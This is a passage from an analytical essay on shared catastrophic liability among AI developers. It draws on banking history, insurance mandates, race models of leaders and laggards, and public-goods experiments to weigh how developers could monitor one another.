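If A has to cover whatever B can't pay, it has to care how rich B is. Suppose B pays $60 billion to its shareholders and has $40 billion left. B would then be $47 billion short of its assessment when D failed, and A would owe most of that.

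Halpern, Trebilcock and Turnbull (1980) made a similar argument to explain why the law usually limits shareholders' liability to what they invest. As Easterbrook and Fischel describe it in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985), without this limit creditors would be more likely to reach a shareholder's personal wealth if the other shareholders were poorer, so a rich investor would pay less than a poor one for the same share. Shareholders would also have to check that their co-owners weren't giving away assets or selling their shares to people with less money.

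*Limitation of Liability and the Ownership Structure of the Firm* (Winton, 1993) models how shareholders' liability affects who owns a firm. In the model, owners monitor managers more closely when they have committed more of their wealth, and promising to pay later can be cheaper than handing over money now. Under shared liability, A could therefore keep its $300 billion invested and still have a reason to watch D. But if nobody can observe how rich the owners are, only relatively poor investors will hold the shares in equilibrium. Winton's remedy is to verify shareholders' wealth and restrict share transfers, both of which cost something.

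The Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot had predicted the same outcome for British banks whose shareholders had unlimited liability. He thought these shareholders risked all their property "because they have no property". Hickson and Turner (2002), in *The Trading of Unlimited Liability Bank Shares*, tested his prediction on the Ulster Banking Company, using the occupations and wills of people who acquired its shares between 1874 and 1879. They found that the shares did not pass to the poor, even when bank failures looked more likely. A committee of shareholders had to approve each transfer, and the people running the bank included its largest and wealthiest shareholders, who had good reason to be strict. The law also kept sellers liable after they sold, for three years under the original legislation and for one year if the bank had registered under a later act, as this one had.

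This is encouraging because it suggests a group can stop its rich members from quietly handing their obligations to poor ones. But rich shareholders could also escape those obligations if their banks adopted limited liability. In October 1878 the City of Glasgow Bank failed, and its depositors recovered their money in full while most of its shareholders went bankrupt. *The secondary market for bank shares in nineteenth-century Britain* (Acheson and Turner, 2008) reports that shareholders of other banks then pressed hard for limited liability. Parliament passed an act to help the banks convert, and nearly all did. AI developers might well accept shared liability while catastrophe seems remote, then lobby to repeal it as soon as one of them has to pay.

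Pro rata liability avoids much of the need to watch other members' wealth, since A's bill no longer depends on what B can pay. Carney (1998), in *Limited Liability*, cites American Express, which had unlimited pro rata liability until 1965 and as many as 25,000 shareholders. But victims have to collect from each member separately. From 1865 to 1932, shareholders of American banks owed a pro rata payment if their bank failed, and the authorities collected only 50.8% of what they owed. Collecting from four developers would be easier than collecting from thousands of shareholders, so pro rata assessments seem the better choice here. However, they don't remove the cap on what B and C can lose or give A a reason to join.

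### Would the richest firm join?

Suppose each of the four firms has a 1% chance each year of causing the $350 billion loss. A then expects to pay $2.00 billion a year toward B's failures, $2.07 billion toward C's and $2.08 billion toward D's, about $6.15 billion in total. B, C and D together expect to pay $0.5 billion a year toward A's. That money goes to A's victims after A has lost everything, so A's owners get nothing in return. A therefore has no financial reason to join voluntarily.

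The others don't either. B would pay about $2.04 billion a year, C $0.81 billion and D $0.40 billion, and the money would always go to victims. Each payment is about 2% of the firm's assets, so the scheme doesn't treat A especially harshly for its size, but A would save the most by staying out.

A might still join if a rival's catastrophe would hurt it anyway. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, warns of an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident that helped turn the American public against the whole industry. If joining let A halve the risk at all three rivals, its expected assessments would also halve, to about $3.1 billion a year. Ignoring monitoring costs, membership would pay only if each rival's catastrophe would cost A more than $205 billion in lost business, about two-thirds of everything it owns. Losses that large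 are possible if governments respond by shutting down the AI industry. But A could also pay for safety work at D without promising to compensate D's victims.

If A stays out, a failure at D would bankrupt both B and C and still leave $190 billion unpaid. Cutting D's risk by one percentage point would be worth $1 billion to B and $0.4 billion to C, so even together they would not gain enough to justify the $1.5 billion inspection programme that A would have bought alone.

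Legislators can make membership compulsory, as a statute along Friedman's lines would. They would then have to stop A from shielding its assets while remaining a member on paper. Carney notes that large companies have increasingly put risky activities into separate subsidiaries as catastrophic liabilities have grown. If A moved its AI work into a subsidiary with $20 billion, and the law reached only the subsidiary, the group would have a second D in place of A. The statute would have to reach the parent's assets, and probably keep former members liable for some years, as the banking laws did.

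Closing these routes makes it more attractive to stop developing AI altogether, particularly for a conglomerate that earns most of its money elsewhere. Whether its exit would make the public safer depends on who replaces it. If A's researchers and customers move to D, a firm with $20 billion to lose will have replaced one with $300 billion to lose.

### Compulsory insurance and the problem of captives

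Trout's alternative would require each developer to insure its own catastrophes, ideally through a mutual. In his 2025 article, he favours a "narrow, deep and restrictive" insurance mandate over a "broad, shallow and permissive" one. The narrow mandate would exclude routine losses and bar pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

In his mutual, premiums would depend on each member's risk and level of activity. If each of the four firms had to insure the full $350 billion, a premium equal to the expected loss at a 1% annual risk would be $3.5 billion a year. The firms already expect to lose part of this from their own accidents, since A has $300 billion at risk and D has $20 billion. The table shows how much more each would pay under the two schemes, in billions of dollars a year.

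| Firm | Assets | Extra cost under shared liability | Extra cost under compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 6.15 | 0.50 |
| B | 100 | 2.04 | 2.50 |
| C | 40 | 0.81 | 3.10 |
| D | 20 | 0.40 | 3.30 |
| Total | | 9.40 | 9.40 |

Both schemes transfer the same expected losses from victims to developers, so the total is the same. Shared liability charges most of those losses to A, the richest firm, which gives it a reason to leave. Under insurance, each firm pays for the uncovered risk it creates, which is much easier for A to accept but may ruin D.

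Left alone, A would probably choose a captive. Trout expects the largest AI companies to do this as insurers exclude catastrophic AI risks, and says companies such as Google and Microsoft already insure themselves this way. A captive pays claims with its parent's money, so it doesn't add much to what victims can recover. Trout also considers captives too close to their parents to act as a real check on them.

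Barring captives would improve the inspection of A, which is the weakest part of peer monitoring. A's peers pay only the last $50 billion of a $350 billion loss it causes, while a mutual that insured the whole loss would have seven times as much at stake. The mutual would have to leave A with a large deductible, because a fully insured A would lose little from its own accident. But even with a $100 billion deductible, the mutual would have $250 billion at stake.

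The mutual's source of money is less clear. Premiums from the four firms would come to $14 billion a year, so saving up for one catastrophe would take 25 years. At these risks, there is a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in that time. The mutual would therefore need the right to demand more money from its members after a loss, which is effectively an assessment. A owns about two-thirds of the group's assets and would have to provide most of the extra money. This brings back the participation problem, and might also give A enough influence over the mutual to weaken the inspections of A. Trout's argument that a mutual is independent because no single policyholder controls its board is weaker when the mutual depends on A's money to stay solvent.

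Trout accepts that pooling does little to spread risks of this kind, but argues that an insurer with a lot to lose will work hard to prevent the loss. More recently, in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) suggested that societal-scale AI risks may need catastrophe bonds and government backstops as well as a mutual for frontier developers. They think ordinary insurers could offer coverage in the billions for AI agents by 2030 if the industry cooperates, but a $350 billion loss would far exceed that. A government backstop would cover the rest, but taxpayers would then bear part of the loss that the scheme was supposed to move to developers.

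### Keeping small developers in the market

A premium of $3.5 billion would take 17.5% of D's assets every year. A start-up with $2 billion couldn't pay for its first year.

Keeping such a firm out may be right. If it really has a 1% yearly chance of doing $350 billion of damage, it imposes $3.5 billion a year of expected harm on other people, and its products may not be worth that. But nobody can measure the 1% reliably, and a mutual's existing members, who would estimate it, would gain from overestimating the risk of a new competitor.

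Trout points out that the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which shields insurers from much American antitrust law, doesn't protect boycotts, so the mutual couldn't arbitrarily refuse a developer. But a very high premium would have the same effect as a refusal and would be harder to challenge. If a mutual fails to form, his fallback is a joint-underwriting company, a risk pool through which the government more or less forces insurers to offer coverage, though he expects its premiums to be higher than a mutual's. Small developers would need an outside body to review the rates under either arrangement.

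Legislators could instead scale the required coverage to a developer's activity, perhaps measured by compute or by how widely customers use its models. Trout thinks that even crude premiums based on company size and deployment would discourage excessive activity. This seems reasonable for misuse by customers, since a firm with a tenth as many users probably has fewer dangerous ones.

Required insurance works less well if one small developer can build a model that is dangerous before many people use it. Suppose A must carry $350 billion of cover and D, whose assessment weight is a twelfth of A's, must carry a twelfth as much. D then needs only $29 billion of cover, at a premium of about $0.3 billion a year. But if D causes the full loss, its insurance and its own assets together leave about $300 billion unpaid. If the other members had to pay the rest, A would owe $190 billion, only a little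 less than the $208 billion it would owe without the insurance.

A better measure might be what a developer's models can do. Trout notes that insurers can test live AI systems quite cheaply by having people try to make them misbehave. A small firm could carry modest coverage until its models showed a dangerous capability in such tests, and full coverage from then on. This would let most start-ups begin work without a multibillion-dollar premium. But it would give them a reason to avoid discovering dangerous capabilities, so someone other than the developer would have to run the tests.

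## Models and field data on risk-taking by leaders and laggards

In the calculations so far, each firm's yearly probability of catastrophe was fixed except for any reduction from monitoring. But a developer chooses much of its own risk, and its choice may depend on whether it is ahead or behind. If laggards want to gamble and leaders don't, A might be willing to pay for monitoring at D, but D might refuse any rule worth enforcing.

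### Why a firm that is behind might gamble

Suppose the developer with the best model at the end of the year will win business worth $10 billion, and D is 10 points behind the leader on whatever scale customers use. Each firm can follow a cautious research plan or a bold one. Both plans add the same number of points on average, but the standard deviation is 5 points for the cautious plan and 15 for the bold one. If results are independent and normally distributed, D has an 8% chance of finishing first when both firms are cautious and a 26% chance when only D is bold. Even if the bold plan were 5 points worse on average, it would give D a 17% chance. The leader should stay cautious whatever D does, because making its own results less predictable would make it more likely to lose first place.

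In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson proved a general version of this. In their model, two players' choices affect how much the gap between them fluctuates, but not which way it moves on average. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind.

The laggard may also want to take a different research path from the leader. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms that each choose between two paths. If both choose the same path, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same. Suppose the better path has a 50% chance of success and the other 45%. If the leader takes the better path and the laggard takes the other, the laggard has a 22.5% chance of gaining a step and a 27.5% chance of losing one. It loses ground on average, but copying the leader would give it no chance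 of catching up. The leader would prefer to copy the laggard, so in equilibrium both randomise, and the leader picks the better path more often.

This result holds only if the two paths are almost equally promising and there are only two firms. Cabral compares the model to sailing, where the leader of a two-boat race covers the other boat but the leader of a larger fleet has a much harder problem. He suspects that research races are similar, so the result carries over to several AI developers only loosely. If it does carry over, monitoring would be harder, because D would tend to choose the methods that the leader's inspectors know least about.

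However, this does not yet show that D would be less safe, because D might bet on an unusual but harmless architecture. Being behind makes a catastrophe more likely only if the bold plan is also the more dangerous one, perhaps because it saves time on testing.

Suppose it is, and that it adds one percentage point to D's yearly probability of causing a $350 billion catastrophe. D's better chance of finishing first is worth about $1.85 billion, while the extra risk costs it only $0.2 billion, because it is judgment-proof beyond its $20 billion. If A were 10 points behind instead, the same extra risk would cost it $3 billion, more than it would gain, so it would stay cautious. Being behind therefore gives a developer a reason to gamble, but a rich developer may have too much to lose.

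A shortage of cash can have a similar effect on a firm in any position. Trout lists financial distress among the conditions that can distort a firm's level of care. Suppose D has a 30% chance of running out of money this year, and cancelling $200 million of safety tests would reduce this to 25%. The tests would have cut its probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. If D's owners would lose $20 billion whether it ran out of money or had a catastrophe, the better odds of survival are worth $1 billion to them and the lost safety costs them $0.2 billion.

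Raising D's liability would not change that calculation, but its peers could change it by paying for the tests. A shared-liability group could also make the problem worse, since a large assessment or premium might push a member into distress. A leader that has borrowed heavily to buy compute could be in the same position as D.

### When the leader takes more risk

Models of AI races also let a firm change its safety precautions in response to its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives each team a random capability and lets it choose a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus a number called enmity. When enmity is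 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability, so the weaker team takes more risk. But the stronger team always wins, so in this model the weaker team's risk-taking never causes a disaster. The danger comes from races where both teams are weak. The overall probability of disaster is 33%.

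If both teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety equal to the size of its lead. With a lead of 0.1 it accepts a 90% chance of disaster, and with a lead of 1 it takes no risk. The overall probability of disaster is now 42%, all of it from cases where the leader has a close rival.

This is a problem for peer monitoring, because inspectors who check a rival's safety will probably also learn how capable its models are. That knowledge makes a disaster more likely in the example above, but it can also make one less likely. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities lie between 0 and 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 78% chance of disaster when capabilities are private and 67% when they are public.

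*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extended the model to races in which luck matters. It describes races between states, though the structure would fit firms. A parameter called decisiveness determines how reliably the better performer wins. A side that performs half a point better wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1, and more than 99% of the time when it is 10.

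They again found that the leader cuts corners when it knows its rival is close. Public knowledge can be more or less dangerous overall than private knowledge, depending on how decisive the race is. For one set of values with high enmity, public knowledge was worse only when decisiveness was above about 6. When small leads have little effect on the outcome, openness helps mainly because a weak laggard can see it is beaten and stop taking risks. A shared-liability group could avoid much of the problem by using auditors who report whether a developer meets a safety standard but don't disclose what its models can do.

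In both models, only the winner can cause a disaster, whereas any member of a shared-liability group can. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's precautions count too, both sides took less care, because each got only part of the benefit from its own safety spending. When neither side knows any capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, giving both sides' precautions equal weight cuts safety by half. When each side knows only its own capability and enmity is somewhat lower, players of moderately high capability are the most reckless. The weakest players become more careful, since they will probably lose and want the winner's project to avoid disaster.

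Another of their extensions is relevant to judgment-proof firms. It assumes that some states care less about a disaster than others, and they found that a state that cares more still reduces its own safety when it faces one that cares less. By analogy, D's small assets could make A less careful too, even though A has fifteen times as much to lose.

A laggard can do more direct harm in a race where it can deploy a technology before understanding it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe found that a laggard will not use a risky technology before catching up if enmity is moderate or the laggard is not very capable. It takes that risk when enmity is high and it is reasonably close to the leader.

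A simple calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose a laggard is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys an untested system now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a 60% chance of losing anyway. Deploying is worthwhile if losing is more than a quarter as bad as a disaster. If the chance of winning were only 5%, with the same risk of disaster, losing would have to be more than two-thirds as bad. A leader that expects the laggard to gamble may deploy early itself, since winning first would prevent the laggard's more dangerous attempt.

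By this reasoning, the most dangerous laggard is a strong second or third. A laggard that is far behind has little to gain from cutting corners, unless it is so short of money that it does so to survive.

### Newer race models, and a side effect of sharing liability

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models firms racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. In the model, every firm loses the same amount in a catastrophe, whichever firm causes it, so this loss doesn't affect a firm's decision whether to deploy before its rival. The firms always deploy too early for society's good, sometimes even when they expect to lose by deploying, because waiting would be worse for them.

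Ordinary liability breaks this symmetry by making the firm that causes the catastrophe pay more than the others. Shared liability partly restores it. Suppose A believes that if it doesn't release a poorly tested system, D will release a similar one with the same 1% chance of a $350 billion catastrophe. Under ordinary liability, releasing the system costs A an expected $3 billion and leaving it to D costs nothing. Under shared liability, leaving it to D costs A an expected $2.08 billion, so going first adds only $0.92 billion. If going first is worth $2 billion to A, it will hold back under ordinary liability but release the system under shared liability.

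For losses above about $495 billion, A would lose everything whether it or D caused the catastrophe, so liability would give A no reason to let D go first.

The public is worse off if both firms release their systems or if each hurries to be first, but not if A merely takes D's place. Friedman's scheme gives A a strong reason to stop D, and monitoring is the safe way to do that. But if A can't find out what D is doing or can't change it, the same assessment gives A a reason to race. This seems a more serious objection to shared liability than the ordinary moral hazard Friedman discusses, and it applies most to members with the largest assessment weights.

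*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) separates how fast a firm moves from how much danger it creates. Two firms choose their development speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. The paper measures how far development has outrun safety research by the gap between the leading firm's capability and the research. In one pattern of behaviour the paper studies, the follower always races, while the leader races until it is a chosen distance beyond the safety research, then pauses until either the research or the follower catches up.

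The leader decides how far the frontier moves beyond what safety research can handle, while the follower works on capabilities that the leader already has. Judging the firms by their speed would miss this difference, and would make the follower look reckless and the leader responsible. The leader's influence over the frontier makes it more worrying that A, if it is also the leader, gets the least outside monitoring.

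Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting the same resources among more firms increases the total spent on speed and raises the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk, depending on the number of firms. So lending money to a struggling laggard is a less reliable remedy than it looked in the example of D's cancelled tests. Its peers would do better to pay for specific safety work than to give it cash.

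### Evidence from an experiment and from past races

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of online participants raced as companies developing a technology. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, which the two shared if they tied.

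A player who had chosen unsafely and then won or tied the race could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafely, multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. A player in the 90% group who chose unsafely in half the rounds would face a 45% chance of a setback.

The results supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. The finding in the title comes from analyses the researchers decided on afterwards, using 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

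In the fullest of these analyses, if both players had just chosen safely, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move (*p* = 0.113). But if a player had just chosen unsafely against a safe opponent, the estimates suggest that a bigger lead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely.

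The opponent's behaviour was a stronger predictor. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen safely, the odds that the participant would next choose unsafely were about 80% higher if the opponent had just made an unsafe choice. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that none of these associations establishes cause and effect.

If the pattern carries over to companies, it is fairly encouraging for mutual policing. Differences in participants' taste for risk, which no inspector could change, mattered less than what their opponents did. A group that could show each member that its rivals were being careful might remove much of the pressure to cut corners. But a setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't show whether participants would have policed each other.

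Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four historical races, one for each combination of a small or large gap with public or private information. In 1957 the United States Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, so it had been in the lead while behaving like a desperate laggard. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, by contrast, everyone could see that the gap was small. The Americans hurried and launched a satellite within four months.

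In the other two cases, countries held back from building nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil could have built them but were known to be far behind, and they stayed out of the race. South Africa built a few in secret, and its rivals, unaware of its progress, did not build their own.

These cases illustrate the theory more than they test it, because the researchers chose one example for each combination. The missile race is also mainly evidence about speed, and it doesn't show that American engineers took less care with each missile. It does show that a competitor's belief about its position can matter as much as the position itself. AI developers often learn about each other's unreleased models from rumours, so two of them could each believe they were behind.

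Finance and sport supply far more observations than the history of weapons, and researchers can see the results quickly. A fund manager who is behind at midyear can buy riskier shares, and a weightlifter who is behind can attempt a heavier weight. But a weightlifter who fails loses a place in the rankings, and a fund's losses fall on clients who agreed to bear some risk. Neither setting can show whether a company would accept a small increase in the chance of killing strangers. At most, these data can establish that falling behind makes people want more variable results, which is the first step in the argument about laggards.

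Airlines that are short of money are a closer comparison to AI developers, because crashes are rare and kill people who had no say in the maintenance budget. They would be a good test of whether financial distress reduces care, but a weaker test of how rank affects risk-taking, since an unprofitable airline doesn't usually expect one risky flight to make it the market leader. Airlines also have a long history of accidents and minor incidents to study, which AI developers won't have if things go well. Suppose two laggards each have a 2% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and two leaders each have a 1% chance. Over 25 years, the laggards would cause one catastrophe on average and the leaders half of one. That is too few to show which group was more dangerous, so a shared-liability group would need to track near misses and skipped tests instead.

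### Would different risk appetites stop members from policing each other?

A group whose members differ in risk appetite may still be able to police them. Suppose the group wants to ban the bold plan that gives D a better chance of overtaking the leader. D would lose $1.85 billion in expected business and save $0.2 billion from its own lower risk, so it would oppose the ban. But A, B and C would together save $3.3 billion a year in expected assessments. They could pay D $2 billion to accept the ban, and all four firms could be better off.

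Other members would learn from such a payment that proposing something dangerous is profitable. A leader's payment to a laggard to drop a project also looks much like a bribe not to compete. The antitrust exemption in Friedman's statute might not cover such a deal, and perhaps shouldn't.

Technical help might work better than money. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, because each side may do better by keeping it than by breaking it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is within certain limits.

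D might also suspect the motives behind a rule. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman named the strategy of profiting by making competitors less efficient "raising rivals' costs". A compulsory audit that costs every developer $500 million a year would take 0.17% of A's assets and 2.5% of D's. A might support the audit even if it did nothing for safety, because the expense could drive D out of the market. D cannot easily tell whether A is worried about its $208 billion assessment or wants fewer competitors.

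One way to find out is to ask A to pay. An audit that cut D's risk by a percentage point would be worth $2.08 billion a year to A, so A should be willing to cover D's $500 million. A company that only wanted to weaken D would refuse. Sharing the cost of monitoring by assessment weight, which earlier seemed useful mainly for buying more monitoring, would therefore also make the leader's proposals more believable. It wouldn't settle every dispute, because A could still propose rules that delay D's work instead of costing it money.

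Members may also disagree because they read the evidence differently. Suppose a new type of model is too dangerous to release, and each of the four developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If any of them can release it alone, the chance that at least one does is 34%. This is the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic member decides for everyone. It can happen even if all the members have the same risk appetite, so making their appetites more alike would not remove it.

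Requiring a developer to get one other member's independent agreement that a release is safe would be a fairly modest rule, but it would help a lot. At least two of the four would then have to make the same mistake, and the probability of that is about 5%. The real improvement would be smaller, because developers use similar tests and would tend to make the same errors. A laggard hoping to overtake the leader also has a reason to believe good news about its own model. The rule would achieve nothing if two laggards agreed to approve each other's releases.

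Defenders of mutual policing can reply that members don't need to agree on how much risk is acceptable, only on a minimum standard that each can exceed if it likes. This is often a good answer. Suppose a package of tests would cut every member's risk by one point, like the shared tool described earlier, and cost $1 billion per firm. If each firm paid for its own tests, D would vote against the package because it would gain only $0.60 billion a year. But if they split the $4 billion bill by assessment weight, A would pay $2.4 billion, B $1 billion, C $0.4 billion and D $0.2 billion. All four would gain, even though A values the tests fifteen times as highly as D does.

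The reply is weakest when the dangerous practice is also the laggard's best chance of catching up. If the package banned the bold plan, D would lose another $1.85 billion and would vote no. A standard that needed everyone's agreement would then leave out the practice that most needed banning. The group could instead decide by majority vote or weight the votes by assessment. Weighting by assessment would give A 60% of the votes, enough to set the standard alone, which would confirm D's suspicions.

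Laggards would be easier to win over if the minimum standard applied to a developer only once its models could do something dangerous. The leader would reach that point first and would have to slow down while D was still free to catch up. D would face the same limit when it got there, but it would no longer be behind and so would have less reason to gamble. This resembles the pause in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, except that the leader there chooses when to stop. The leader would be the firm most likely to object to a binding standard, because it would be giving up some or all of its lead to make the group safer.

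## Laboratory experiments with unequal players

Economists have tested who pays for a shared good by having students play games for small sums of money. In the usual public goods game, each player receives tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put in a common pot. Every player then earns something for each token in the pot, whoever put it there. Researchers can make one player "large" by giving that player more tokens or a higher return from the pot.

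### When some players have more money

Buckley and Croson (2006), in *Income and wealth heterogeneity in the voluntary provision of linear public goods*, put students in groups of four for ten rounds. Each round, two members of each group received 25 tokens and the other two received 50. A token was worth one cent to a player who kept it, or half a cent to each of the four members if the player contributed it. Each contributed token therefore left the group as a whole better off but the contributor half a cent worse off.

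Rich and poor players gave about the same number of tokens. The difference of roughly 1.6 tokens a round was not statistically significant. Poorer players gave a larger share of their tokens, by 11 percentage points. The result was similar when Buckley and Croson compared players by accumulated earnings instead of income.

Buckley and Croson suggest that players were trying to give a fair share, which in a group of four might mean a quarter of the total. As evidence, they found that for each token a player gave below the group average, the player's next contribution tended to rise by about 0.56 tokens. This is fairly weak support, because someone who gives unusually little in one round for any reason, including carelessness, will probably give more in the next.

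Equal shares would be a poor rule for AI developers. If A, B and C equally split the cost of a $1.5 billion programme to inspect D, each would pay $0.5 billion. C would save only $0.35 billion, so it would refuse.

The experiment is also a weak test of Olson's hypothesis. Everyone gained the same half cent from each contribution, so no member was large in his sense. No player could profit by contributing, so a purely selfish player, rich or poor, would give nothing.

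The experiment by Chan and colleagues, described earlier, is a better test. Buckley and Croson explain that the return on each contribution in that game changed as the pot grew, so even selfish players should have contributed something, and richer ones more. But the rich gave less than predicted and the poor gave more, a pattern Chan, Mestelman and Muller also report for groups of three in the *Handbook of Experimental Economics Results*. If companies behaved similarly, A would still pay for most of the monitoring, but B and C would pay for some of it instead of none.

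One explanation, from Chan, Godby and colleagues in *Equity theory and the voluntary provision of public goods*, is that people feel uncomfortable giving a larger or smaller share of their income than others do. This doesn't fit the students who gave equal amounts out of unequal incomes. It better fits a 1993 experiment by Rapoport and Suleiman, in which the group received the good only if contributions reached a threshold. According to Buckley and Croson, rich and poor players in that experiment gave the same percentage of their income, and unequal groups reached the threshold less often than equal ones.

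The origin of players' money might also matter, since a developer that believes it earned its lead may resent paying for everyone else. Cherry, Kroll and Shogren (2005), in *The impact of endowment heterogeneity and origin on public good contributions*, tested both inequality and the origin of players' endowments. Unequal endowments lowered contributions, but their origin made no significant difference. Kroll, Cherry and Shogren (2007), in *The impact of endowment heterogeneity and origin on contributions in best-shot public good games*, tested a game in which only the largest contribution counts and reported that origin might matter there. If so, a sense of having earned one's wealth could matter more for shared detection tools than for inspections.

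Across the experiments, giving players unequal amounts of money has no consistent effect on total contributions. In *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*, Reuben and Riedl (2013) count three earlier studies in which it lowered contributions, two in which it raised them and two in which it made no difference.

### When players can punish each other

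Reuben and Riedl's experiment varied the players' stakes as well as their money, and let some groups police themselves. Groups of three stayed together for ten periods. An ordinary member received 20 points each period, and every point in the pot paid half a point to each member.

There were three kinds of unequal group. In the first, a rich member received 40 points and could contribute all of them. In the second, the rich member also received 40 points but could contribute no more than 20. In the third, everyone received 20 points, but one member, who was large in Olson's sense, earned 0.75 points from each point in the pot.

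In some groups, players could also punish each other. After seeing everyone's contributions, a player could spend one point to take three points from another player. The table shows average contributions per period, with the share of the player's endowment in brackets.

| Type of group | Player | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Everyone | 4.2 (21%) | 16.2 (81%) |
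| One rich member, no cap | Rich | 9.1 (23%) | 28.3 (71%) |
| | Others | 7.5 (37%) | 15.4 (77%) |
| One rich member, capped at 20 | Rich | 9.4 (24%) | 15.3 (38%) |
| | Others | 6.8 (34%) | 15.7 (78%) |
| One member with a larger stake | Larger stake | 9.9 (49%) | 14.6 (73%) |
| | Others | 8.6 (43%) | 12.2 (61%) |

Without punishment, the member with the larger stake received 43% of the benefit from the pot and supplied 36% of the contributions. With punishment, it supplied 37%. It gave more points than the others, but its share of the contributions was smaller than its share of the benefit, the opposite of what the exploitation hypothesis predicts.

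This suggests that when a good is too expensive for any member to buy alone, the largest member won't necessarily bear a disproportionate share of what the group buys. It isn't a refutation, because the member with the larger stake still lost a quarter of a point on every point it gave, so the group was not privileged and Olson's model would have predicted no contributions from anyone.

Punishment had its biggest effect on rich members who were free to give everything, roughly tripling their contributions. Reuben and Riedl inferred the standard players were enforcing from who punished whom, and for what. They focused on groups that usually fell short of full contributions, since several standards would look the same in the others. When the rich member could give all 40 of its points, players punished as if it should give about twice as much as the others. When it could give only 20 of its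 40 points, they punished as if everyone should give the same number.

The players with unequal stakes disagreed about how much each should contribute. The member with the larger stake punished the others as if they should match its contribution, while the others punished that member as if it should give twice as much as they did. The disagreement was less clear when Reuben and Riedl included the groups that had usually contributed everything.

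Developers would probably have the same argument, since A's stake in D is six times C's. If they split the cost of inspecting D by assessment weight, A would pay 63%. A might call an equal split fair, and C might think A should pay more than 63%. This potential dispute is another reason to put the percentages in the statute. Legislators should be careful about capping A's payments, though, because the other firms might come to treat the cap as the fair amount.

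People disagreed even when self-interest wasn't involved. Reuben and Riedl also asked 225 students who weren't playing what each member ought to contribute. For equal groups, 59% said that everyone should give the maximum, compared with only 31% for groups with unequal stakes.

Rich and poor members punished about the same amount, and the poor were quite willing to punish the rich. However, a poor player in this game gained as much from a point contributed by a rich player as from any other point. Under shared liability, the other members gain far less when A becomes safer than when D does. The experiment gives no evidence that they would monitor A for so little benefit, so it doesn't weaken the earlier conclusion that a shared-liability group would hardly watch its richest member.

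Punishment raised contributions but did not significantly raise average earnings, because players spent points on punishing and lost points when others punished them. In an earlier experiment, from 2009, Reuben and Riedl found that members who benefited less from the pot were reluctant to give more even after being punished. They also describe a 2012 experiment by Nikiforakis and colleagues in which groups with unequal benefits earned less than equal groups because members retaliated more. A developer that resents an inspection could retaliate by demanding an equally intrusive one.

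Unequal power to punish seems to matter less. Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) made some players' punishments more effective than others'. According to Reuben and Riedl's summary, the inequality didn't change how much groups cooperated, as long as the average power to punish stayed the same.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In these games, several players' punishments could add up, but sometimes one punishment is enough. If any developer can prove that D skipped its safety tests and report this to a regulator, the others gain nothing by reporting it again. Economists call this a volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone benefits if at least one person acts, but each would rather somebody else did.

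Suppose acting costs *K* and everyone gains *U*, which is larger than *K*, if anyone acts. If *n* identical players each act with probability *p*, a player is indifferent between acting and waiting when the chance that nobody else acts equals *K/U*:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ = *K/U*.

If the cost of acting is half the gain, each player will act 50% of the time in a group of two, but only 16% in a group of five. Psychologists call this decline diffusion of responsibility.

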